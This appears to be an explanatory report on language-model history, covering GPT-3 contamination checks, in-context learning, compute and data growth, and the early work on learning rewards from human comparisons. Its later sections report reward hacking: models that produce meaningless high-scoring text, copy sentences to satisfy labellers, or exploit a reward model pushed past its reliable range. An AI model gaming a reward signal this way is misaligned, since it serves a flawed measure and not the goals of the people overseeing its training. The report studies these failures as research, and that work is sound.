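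| Benchmark | Flagged questions (per cent) | Score on all questions | Score on clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 17 | 71.2 | 71.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 29 | 82.3 | 79.3 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 60 | 88.6 | 86.2 |
| LAMBADA | 43 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 94 | 69.8 | 68.4 |

(The Winograd row follows the detailed results; the main text of the paper says 45 per cent.)

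Many of the matches were harmless. GPT-3 had seen SQuAD's Wikipedia passages, but the researchers found none of the questions and answers in the matches they inspected. The Winograd overlap was real, with 132 of its 273 problems in the training data in a different format. PIQA was less clear. Removing the flagged questions caused a similar drop in the score of a model 25 times smaller, which had much less capacity to memorise, so those questions may have been easier. OpenAI marked both results with an asterisk. It dropped several language-modelling benchmarks because the training data contained almost all of their text.

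This check has two weaknesses. The clean questions may be easier or harder than the flagged ones, which could hide an effect of memorisation or create a false appearance of one. The search also finds only matching sequences of words, so it would miss a paraphrased question.

### Does the prompt teach a task or identify one?

In-context learning improves a model's answers, but the demonstrations may only help the model recognise a task it learned in pre-training, rather than teach it a new one. Brown and colleagues thought this varied by task. Translation has to come from pre-training, because a few dozen sentence pairs can't teach a language. They considered new learning more likely for artificial puzzles, such as removing random symbols from a word ("s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" for "succession"). GPT-3 solved 8 per cent of these symbol-removal puzzles with no demonstrations, 45 per cent with one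 and 67 per cent with 100.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested what models take from demonstrations by replacing the correct labels with random ones, so a prompt for judging film reviews might call a glowing review "negative". If a model learned the task from the pairs of inputs and labels, random labels should ruin its performance. The study used 16 demonstrations and six language models, including the base version of GPT-3. It ran each model in two ways, choosing either the most probable label for the input or the label that made the input most probable.

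In nearly all of these 12 set-ups, random labels lowered scores by no more than 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. Even labels that were always wrong usually gave better results than having no demonstrations. But in one set-up they lowered classification scores by nearly 10 points, so some models did use the labels.

Other changes to the demonstrations often lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups tested. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label, but by at most 2 when it chose the label that best predicted the input. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format.

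These results are good evidence that models often recognise familiar tasks, but they do not rule out learning from the prompt. All 26 datasets involved classification or multiple choice, with common tasks such as judging sentiment, and GPT-3 was tested on only six. Correct labels add little for a model that can already judge sentiment, but a model could learn an invented rule only from the pairs. The symbol puzzles are closer to that case, though the large gain from a single demonstration suggests that part of the improvement there also came from recognising the task.

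There are competing theories of how this works. Min and colleagues cite an analysis by Xie and colleagues that treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which the demonstrations change how probable each known task is. In simplified form:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt), summed over the tasks

Film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" make sentiment classification the most probable task even if some labels are wrong, which fits the results with random labels. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) also cites a 2022 paper in which Dai, Sun and colleagues compare in-context learning to gradient descent. On their account, the model's calculations on the prompt act like training steps, although its parameters stay fixed. That would be more compatible with the model learning a new task from the prompt.

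### Why a base model made a poor assistant

GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to continue text. It processed an instruction in a prompt as more text to continue, and the most likely continuation may not be what the user wants. When OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 the first sentence of a news story, it often continued with replies, as if the sentence were a tweet. It reliably wrote articles only after they added three examples to the prompt. Users of an assistant that worked this way would have to find suitable examples for each request, and the examples would take up part of the limited context.

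The training objective also gives every token equal weight. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises an October 2020 workshop on GPT-3, where one participant pointed out that people care much more about a wrong age than a misplaced preposition. Next-token training also rewards a model for reproducing common errors and prejudices in its training text. GPT-3 sometimes repeated or contradicted itself in longer texts, and it showed racial, gender and religious biases.

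Brown and colleagues expected that scaling up next-token prediction would eventually reach its limits. They suggested learning the training objective from people and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, the approach OpenAI later used for InstructGPT. Participants in the workshop also discussed using human feedback to reduce harmful biases, but Tamkin and colleagues report that it remained unresolved who should give the feedback and how developers should choose those people.

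## How fast data and compute grew from 2012 to 2020, and since

GPT-3's training run used about 670,000 times as much compute as AlexNet's. Estimates of how long training compute took to double range from 3.4 months to more than two years, mostly because they are based on different models and different years.

### From AlexNet to GPT-3

| System | Date | Training examples | Unit | Training compute (FLOP) |
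|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 1.2 million | images | 4.7 × 10^17 |
| Seq2Seq | September 2014 | 650 million | words | 7.3 × 10^18 |
| ResNet | December 2015 | 1.2 million | images | 1.0 × 10^19 |
| Deep Speech 2 | December 2015 | 12,000 | hours of speech | 2.6 × 10^19 |
| Google's translation system | September 2016 | 390 billion | words | 6.9 × 10^21 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | no fixed dataset | games against itself | about 1.4 × 10^23 |
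| BERT-Large | October 2018 | 3.3 billion | words | 2.8 × 10^20 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 11 billion | words or tokens | 1.9 × 10^21 |
| T5-11B | October 2019 | 200 billion | tokens | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 300 billion | tokens | 3.1 × 10^23 |

The compute figures up to AlphaGo Zero follow OpenAI's 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. The figures for BERT-Large, GPT-2 and T5-11B, and the word count for Google's translation system, come from Epoch AI. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its compute figure here is 300,000 times AlexNet's, the ratio OpenAI reported.

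Training compute estimates for the same system can differ several-fold. Epoch AI lists 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP for Seq2Seq, nearly eight times OpenAI's figure, probably because Epoch AI counts all five networks that produced the best translation score.

The simplest estimate of the growth rate uses only the first and last rows. Compute grew by a factor of 670,000 from AlexNet to GPT-3, which is about 19.4 doublings in 92 months, or one every 4.8 months on average. Ending at AlphaGo Zero instead gives 18.2 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.4 months. Ending at T5-11B gives one every 5.3 months.

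### Doubling times for compute

OpenAI fitted a trend to 15 systems from 2012 onwards and found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly tenfold each year. For systems from 1959 to 2012, training compute had doubled about every two years, close to the rate at which the number of transistors on a chip doubles under Moore's law.

In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven later models to OpenAI's list and argued that growth had stalled. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) summarises his result as a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At OpenAI's rate, compute would have doubled 9.1 times in the 31 months between them, growing about 550-fold. The exact ratio is uncertain, and the table above implies 2.2, but both figures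 are far below 550.

*The Colliding Exponentials of AI* counted GPT-3 as evidence that the 3.4-month doubling trend had held, because its training took thousands of petaflop/s-days. But AlphaGo Zero had already used about 1,600 petaflop/s-days in 2017.

Sevilla and colleagues assembled a larger dataset of 123 systems, chosen mainly for citations, historical importance or improvements on the best earlier results. They separated "large-scale" models, which used far more compute than others of their time, from "regular-scale" ones. Their fits show how much the answer depends on the selection:

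| Models | Period | Number of models | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 |
| All | December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 |
| All | September 2012 to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 |
| Regular-scale | 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 |
| Large-scale | September 2015 to December 2017 | 7 | 3.0 |
| Large-scale | December 2017 to February 2022 | 15 | 8.7 |
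| Large-scale | September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 |

The number of systems studied explains little of the gap with OpenAI's estimate. Sevilla and colleagues studied twice as many systems over nearly the same years and still found a doubling time of 3.7 months. The period matters much more, because OpenAI's ended just after DeepMind's unusually large Go programs. Lyzhov's comparison began with one of those programs, so later growth looked very slow.

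The doubling time for all models is longer over the whole period than in either half. The fitted line for 2012 to 2017 ends at about 10^21 FLOP, but the line for 2017 to 2022 starts at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. The gap arises because the Go programs raise the end of the earlier line and the later years include many more models of ordinary size. A single line fitted to all the points spans this gap, so it rises more slowly than either separate line.

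Sevilla and colleagues preferred to explain the data as two trends, in which a few companies began spending far more than everyone else in late 2015. A rough cost estimate of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero supports this, while the estimate for GPT-3 is $4.6 million. But they picked out the large-scale models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that matched. The 9.9-month doubling time is based on 16 models, with a 95 per cent interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months. A looser threshold, applied to models from 2016 onwards, gave 11.6 months. They said they were not confident in the distinction themselves, and listed a chip shortage, the difficulty of running very large clusters and limited budgets as possible reasons for slower growth among the largest models.

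A doubling time of five to six months fits the growth in training compute over the whole period from 2012 to 2020 better than 3.4 months does. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives a similar rate of 4.4-fold a year for notable models since 2010, or a doubling every 5.6 months.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

According to OpenAI, most training runs between 2012 and 2014 used one to eight graphics processors, and the large runs of the next two years used 10 to 100. Adding more processors brought diminishing returns until developers found ways to train with very large batches and could buy specialised chips with faster connections.

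GPT-3's training run took about two weeks, compared with five or six days for AlexNet's. The longer run explains a factor of only about 2.5 of the growth in compute. The remaining factor of roughly 260,000 came almost entirely from using more and faster chips.

Longer runs have contributed more since then. Epoch AI estimated how fast each component had grown for the largest models since 2018:

| Component | Growth per year | Share of compute growth (per cent) |
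|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 40 |
| Length of the run | 1.53-fold | 33 |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 27 |

The shares are based on logarithms because the three factors multiply. The product of the factors is 3.6, below the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly, because developers do not publish all three figures for every model. Utilisation may also have risen by about 10 per cent a year, but data on it were available for only 22 models.

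Run length cannot keep growing at this rate. Better chips and algorithms appear all the time, so a developer who starts later can make faster progress per day. If a run has to finish on a fixed date, its useful output is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

where L is its length in years and g is the combined rate of improvement. The best length is 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year. This gives g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.40 and a best length of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. At the current rate of increase, the longest runs would reach that limit in about May 2027, though the range runs from August 2025 to September 2029. The calculation treats hardware and methods as fixed once a run begins. Developers can add chips partway through, however, and could also respond to the limit by using more chips from the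 start.

Most of the growth in compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, and that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives growth in compute of about 5.2-fold a year, close to the rate for the largest language models.

Chip supply is growing more slowly. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The performance of the fastest AI supercomputers has also grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019. One of them, xAI's Colossus, could repeat GPT-3's two-week training run in under two hours. If clusters grow 2.5-fold a year and training runs become 1.4 times as long each year, training compute will grow only 3.5-fold a year, unless developers spread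 a run over several clusters or use a larger share of each cluster.

### Training compute since 2020

Epoch AI's current estimate for the largest language models is fivefold growth a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. Its 90 per cent interval runs from fourfold to sixfold. The total increase comes to about 10,000-fold. Individual estimates show the progression:

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
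|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 |

Epoch AI calls the training compute estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. It based its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on comments that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", which is consistent with anything from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4's training run is the largest for which Epoch AI has an estimate.

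Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, well short of 10,000 times. Most of the difference comes from starting at GPT-3. Epoch AI fits its trend to the five largest models at any time, and in 2020 GPT-3 was far ahead of nearly all the others. Google's mT5, for example, used about a quarter as much compute as GPT-3. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute doubled every 5.8 months on average.

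The models trained with the most compute have not always been the best. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used about 2.5 times GPT-4's compute, according to figures Epoch AI listed later, but did not clearly outperform other developers' best models.

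Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, until GPT-5 was released in August 2025. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than the model before it, GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI had no exact figure for either.

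Its explanation is that reinforcement learning for reasoning had become a better use of compute than more pre-training. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on everything after it. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, a model trained with the new methods could match earlier performance with a tenth of the pre-training. OpenAI still needed experiments and suitable training data to apply these methods to a larger model, and it had little time because of competition.

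GPT-5's final training run was smaller, but OpenAI was not necessarily using less compute overall. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and projected $9 billion for 2025. Part of that money pays for experiments, which the training figures don't include.

### Growth in training data

Published growth rates for data differ even more than those for compute:

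| Datasets covered | Growth per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Language, 1990 to 2022 | 1.7-fold | 16 |
| Vision, up to 2022 | 1.2-fold | 40 |
| All fields, since 2010 (Our World in Data) | about 2.4-fold | 9 to 10 |
| Large language models, since 2010 (Our World in Data) | threefold | 7.6 |
| Language, since 2010 (Epoch AI) | 3.7-fold | 6.4 |

The first two rows come from a 2022 fit to 79 language models and 55 vision models, which found that training datasets grew by 0.22 orders of magnitude a year for language and 0.09 for vision. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 0.22 means multiplying by 10^0.22, or 1.66, each year. The language fit starts in 1990, so it averages the rapid recent growth with two slower decades. About a third of the vision models from 1998 to 2016 used either ImageNet or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so the typical vision dataset hardly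 grew.

The 3.7-fold rate also reflects a change in which models researchers published. Until 2020, Epoch AI's list includes dozens of language models trained on two million words or fewer, mostly academic experiments on the same small test collections, but it includes almost none from later years. Losing these small datasets would make the fitted line steeper even if the largest datasets stayed the same size.

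The largest datasets have grown more slowly than the fit suggests. The large version of word2vec was trained on 33 billion words in October 2013, and Alibaba's Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, an increase of about 1,100-fold, or 1.8-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that Google's translation system had slightly more text in 2016 than OpenAI later collected for GPT-3, although Google never published the exact size of its internal data.

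Growth since GPT-3 has been faster. OpenAI collected 499 billion tokens for it, so Qwen3's dataset was 72 times as large, which works out at 2.4-fold a year. Several developers of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, have published their figures:

| Model | Date | Dataset (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | July 2023 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | April 2024 | 15 |
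| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 15 |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 16 |
| GLM 4.5 (Zhipu AI) | August 2025 | 23 |

Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only 23 trillion for a smaller version released on the same day. The larger number is probably an artefact of working backwards from an estimate of compute.

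Counts for closed models are less reliable. Our World in Data says GPT-4 trained on almost 13 trillion tokens, or about 9.75 trillion words, while Epoch AI lists a dataset of 4.9 trillion words. Epoch AI counts each word only once, so the two figures would match if GPT-4 trained on the same text twice.

### Training past the compute-optimal point

The Chinchilla rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 70B was trained on over 200 tokens per parameter, and Qwen2.5 72B on 250. Qwen3 235B uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token, so it was trained on about 1,600 tokens per parameter in use, although the best ratio for models of this type may be higher than 20.

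This extra training increases the compute needed to reach a given loss, but the smaller model uses about 2 fewer FLOP per token for each parameter saved when it processes or generates text for users.

The table gives rough estimates, based on the refitted Chinchilla formula, of how much text smaller models would need to reach the same loss as a model of Chinchilla's size, which is in the first row. The last column gives the number of tokens a smaller model must process for users before the compute it saves equals the extra compute used to train it.

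| Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Break-even use (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1.4 | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 | – |
| 35 | 3.6 | 104 | 7.7 × 10^23 | 2.5 |
| 17.5 | 29 | about 1,700 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 24 |

Halving the model's size without worsening its performance takes only 30 per cent more training compute, and a widely used model could soon make up for that because it needs less compute each time it runs. Halving it again takes eight times as much text and four times as much compute as training the half-size model, because a smaller model's limited capacity restricts how much extra data can help. These figures extrapolate well beyond the training runs used to fit the formula, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact break-even points.

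Lower running costs may also have influenced GPT-5's size, but Epoch AI was unsure how much. OpenAI could instead have trained a large model and used it to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation.

### How much text is left

Epoch AI estimates that the largest public datasets hold about ten times as much text as the largest models use. Common Crawl alone contains hundreds of trillions of words before filtering. A tenfold reserve would last about 2.6 years if training datasets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, and less than two years if they grew 3.7-fold. The usable reserve is smaller, since OpenAI removed about 99 per cent of the raw crawl when it filtered the data for GPT-3.

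Villalobos and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, expected training datasets to match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032 if the trend continued. Our World in Data cites their paper for the looser claim that useful material could run out within the next few decades. Training past the compute-optimal point brings that date closer because it uses more text for the same compute.

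Developers can stretch a limited supply of text by training on it more than once. Galactica, a model for scientific text that Meta released in 2022, had 120 billion parameters and a dataset of about 110 billion tokens. Epoch AI's compute figure of 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP implies about 440 billion training tokens by the 6ND rule, or four passes through the data. Each repeat uses more compute but adds no new text, so repeats become less useful as the model begins to memorise the data.

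Developers can also generate synthetic data, which is text written by another model. Our World in Data warns that training on it could make models less accurate and more repetitive. Synthetic data also makes compute harder to measure. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute that went into a larger model that wrote its training text. Including it would raise the estimates for some small models considerably, but developers rarely disclose enough to tell which ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training did not involve a larger or more expensive model.

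## 2017 to 2021: rewards learned from human comparisons

A language model that predicts text well may still write a poor summary. Nobody can write a formula for a good summary, but most people can tell which of two is better. Starting in 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used such comparisons to provide the reward in reinforcement learning.

### Goals that people can judge but not define

Reinforcement learning had worked best on tasks with a clear score, such as video games and Go. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks without one. A programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and the robot may satisfy a rough definition without doing what the programmer wanted. Learning from demonstrations does not help if the robot's body is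 too unlike a human's for anyone to show it what to do.

A person could watch the robot and reward it directly, but training can take thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a network, now known as a reward model, to stand in for the person. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent, the network that chooses actions, acts in its environment. Reinforcement learning adjusts it to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
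2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair. The person can also declare a tie or skip the pair.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far.

The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than numerical scores.

### The comparison model and its loss

Let r_A be the total reward that the reward model predicts for clip A, and r_B the total for clip B. The probability that a person prefers A is then

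P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the probability that one beats the other. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward would not change the probabilities.

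The loss for one comparison is the surprise at the person's choice, −ln P(preferred clip). Its slope is −(1 − P) for the preferred clip's reward and +(1 − P) for the other's, so a surprising choice causes a larger correction. Suppose the reward model gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 2, but the person prefers A. The slopes are −0.73 and +0.73, and a step of 0.5 times the slope moves each reward by 0.37:

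| | r_A | r_B | P(A preferred to B) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| After the step | 1.37 | 1.63 | 0.43 | 0.84 |

In practice the step changes the network's parameters, so the rewards of similar clips change too. This is why a few thousand comparisons can guide millions of actions.

To refine their method, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. They also averaged the predictions of three reward models and asked people about the pairs on which those predictions differed most, though on some tasks choosing pairs this way did worse than choosing them at random.

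### Simulated robots, Atari games and a backflip

The first experiments used tasks that already had a reward. The researchers hid it from the agent and used it only to measure the results. They then tried behaviours that had no existing reward.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Mixed, but substantial learning on most |
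| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg by a two-legged robot | 800 | Learned in under an hour of feedback |
| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | 1,300 | Mostly successful |

In ordinary Enduro, where the aim is to overtake other cars, an agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes a car, but people rewarded any progress towards doing so. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never completed the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to judge. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

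People judged less than 1 per cent of the agents' behaviour. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25, so cutting the labelling much further would have saved little money.

The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When all of them came from the start of training, the reward model learned only from an unskilled agent's behavior. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies went on endlessly.

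### The KL penalty for language models

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method at OpenAI to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Here the reward model reads a prompt x and a complete output y, and gives the pair a single number r(x, y). The language model trains on a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × ln[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

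In this formula, ρ is the starting model, π is the model in training and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over π's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from ρ. It is zero if the two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities become more different. If π makes an output 20 times as probable as ρ does, the logarithm is about 3.0, and with β = 0.05 the penalty lowers that output's reward by about 0.15.

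For one task, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to hold the divergence at 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A typical output is then about 22,000 (e^10) times as probable under the new model as under the old one. For an output of 24 tokens, that is a factor of only 1.5 per token.

The penalty keeps the outputs varied, and close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned to judge. Without it, a model that Ziegler and colleagues trained to write cheerful text produced strings like "easily easily easily!", which scored well and meant nothing. The formula for the best possible model under the penalty shows how it works:

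π(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Each output's new probability is its original probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. If β is 0.1, an extra 0.1 of reward makes an output 2.7 times as probable relative to the others. An output that the starting model would almost never write becomes common only if its reward is very high.

### What PPO does

The reward model scores only the finished output, so the training algorithm has to work out which tokens to make more probable. OpenAI used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which Schulman and colleagues had introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It repeats a cycle, set out in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024). Applied to a language model, the cycle is:

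1. The current model writes outputs for a batch of prompts, and each output receives its reward.
2. A second network, the value network, estimates how much reward to expect at each point in the text. The advantage of a token measures how much better things turned out than this estimate.
3. Gradient steps make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. They also improve the value network's estimates.
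4. The updated model writes a new batch, and the cycle starts again.

The advantages are noisy, so a large step could ruin the model. PPO limits the step through its objective. If q is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the batch was written, and A is its advantage, PPO maximises the average of

min(q × A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function holds q between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, raising a good token's probability from 0.10 to 0.12 increases the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. Likewise, lowering a bad token's probability from 0.10 adds nothing once it falls below 0.08. According to *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), clipping approximates TRPO's limit on step size with less computation. TRPO is an older algorithm that Christiano and colleagues had used for their robots.

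Clipping restrains how far each update moves the model from the version that generated the latest batch. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, so the KL penalty penalizes distance from the starting model.

### The summariser that learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues tried four tasks. In two, the model continued a passage from a book, either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarised news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers saw four outputs at a time and chose the best.

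About 5,000 of these choices were enough for the book passages. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88 per cent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for description. Using 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement.

Summarising took 60,000 choices and gave an odd result. The table shows how often labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to each alternative:

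| Alternative | Reddit posts (per cent) | News articles (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries written by people | 96 | 84 |
| Model fine-tuned on those summaries | 97 | 80 |
| Fine-tuned model, then trained on comparisons | 80 | 74 |
| First three sentences of the text | 45 | 40 |

The model had learned to copy sentences from the source, which supplied 98 per cent of its sentences on news articles and 71 per cent on Reddit posts. It chose them with some skill, skipping greetings and other introductory text, but labellers still preferred the source's first three sentences.

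Copied sentences usually stay true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 29 of the copying model's news summaries and 26 of its Reddit summaries were accurate, compared with 19 and 8 for the model fine-tuned on human summaries. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. That does not explain why labellers preferred copied text to summaries written by people, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The reward model had learned the labellers' preferences, which differed from what the researchers wanted. When picking the best of four outputs, two researchers agreed about 60 per cent of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed only about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

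While changing the code, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was trained to produce the text labellers liked least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed the error only after training had finished.

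### Better labels and better summaries

Ziegler and colleagues had retrained the reward model continually on new labels, which left little time to check the labellers' work. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) instead collected labels in large batches for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the least accurate. On a test set of pairs, labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time.

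The final dataset held 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The language models had GPT-3's design, with 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters. OpenAI first fine-tuned them on summaries written by the people who wrote the posts, then trained them with PPO. It used the same order of stages for InstructGPT in 2022.

In 61 per cent of comparisons, people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the ones Reddit users wrote for their own posts. For a model ten times as large, trained only with supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 43 per cent. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better than both, partly because its summaries were longer. After a correction for length, people preferred its summaries about 65 per cent of the time. Reddit users write these summaries casually, so they are a modest standard. But the same model also summarised news articles almost as well as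 a model fine-tuned on news summaries, without having trained on any.

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is not entirely fair, because labellers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues could not spend as much on high-quality example summaries. It therefore remained unclear how much fine-tuning on such examples would have narrowed the gap. Training the larger model with PPO took about 320 GPU-days.

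### When the reward model is pushed too far

A reward model is accurate only for text similar to what it has seen. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training models against an early version of their reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths. With a strong penalty, the summaries improved. As they weakened it, the predicted reward continued to rise while people's ratings fell, and eventually the reward model tended to prefer the summaries that people liked less. This over-optimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. It also happened when they optimised for ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary, but quality peaked earlier and at a lower level.

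One weakness of the reward model was a bias towards length, which encourages padding in a model trained against it. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4 per cent of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6 per cent of the time.

Measuring the decline precisely would take a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model's outputs against these smaller models, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged.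 It generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward followed

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

PPO: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The first term is the gain from optimisation and the second is the damage. For best-of-n, the net gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For PPO, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

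Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. The true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to outputs unlike the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the range of lengths in that data and worse beyond it. Noise in the reward model cannot explain the decline by itself. If the predicted reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high predictions would partly select for high noise, but the true reward would still rise on average.

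The KL penalty gave less protection than intended in these experiments. The true reward at a given divergence was the same with or without it, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

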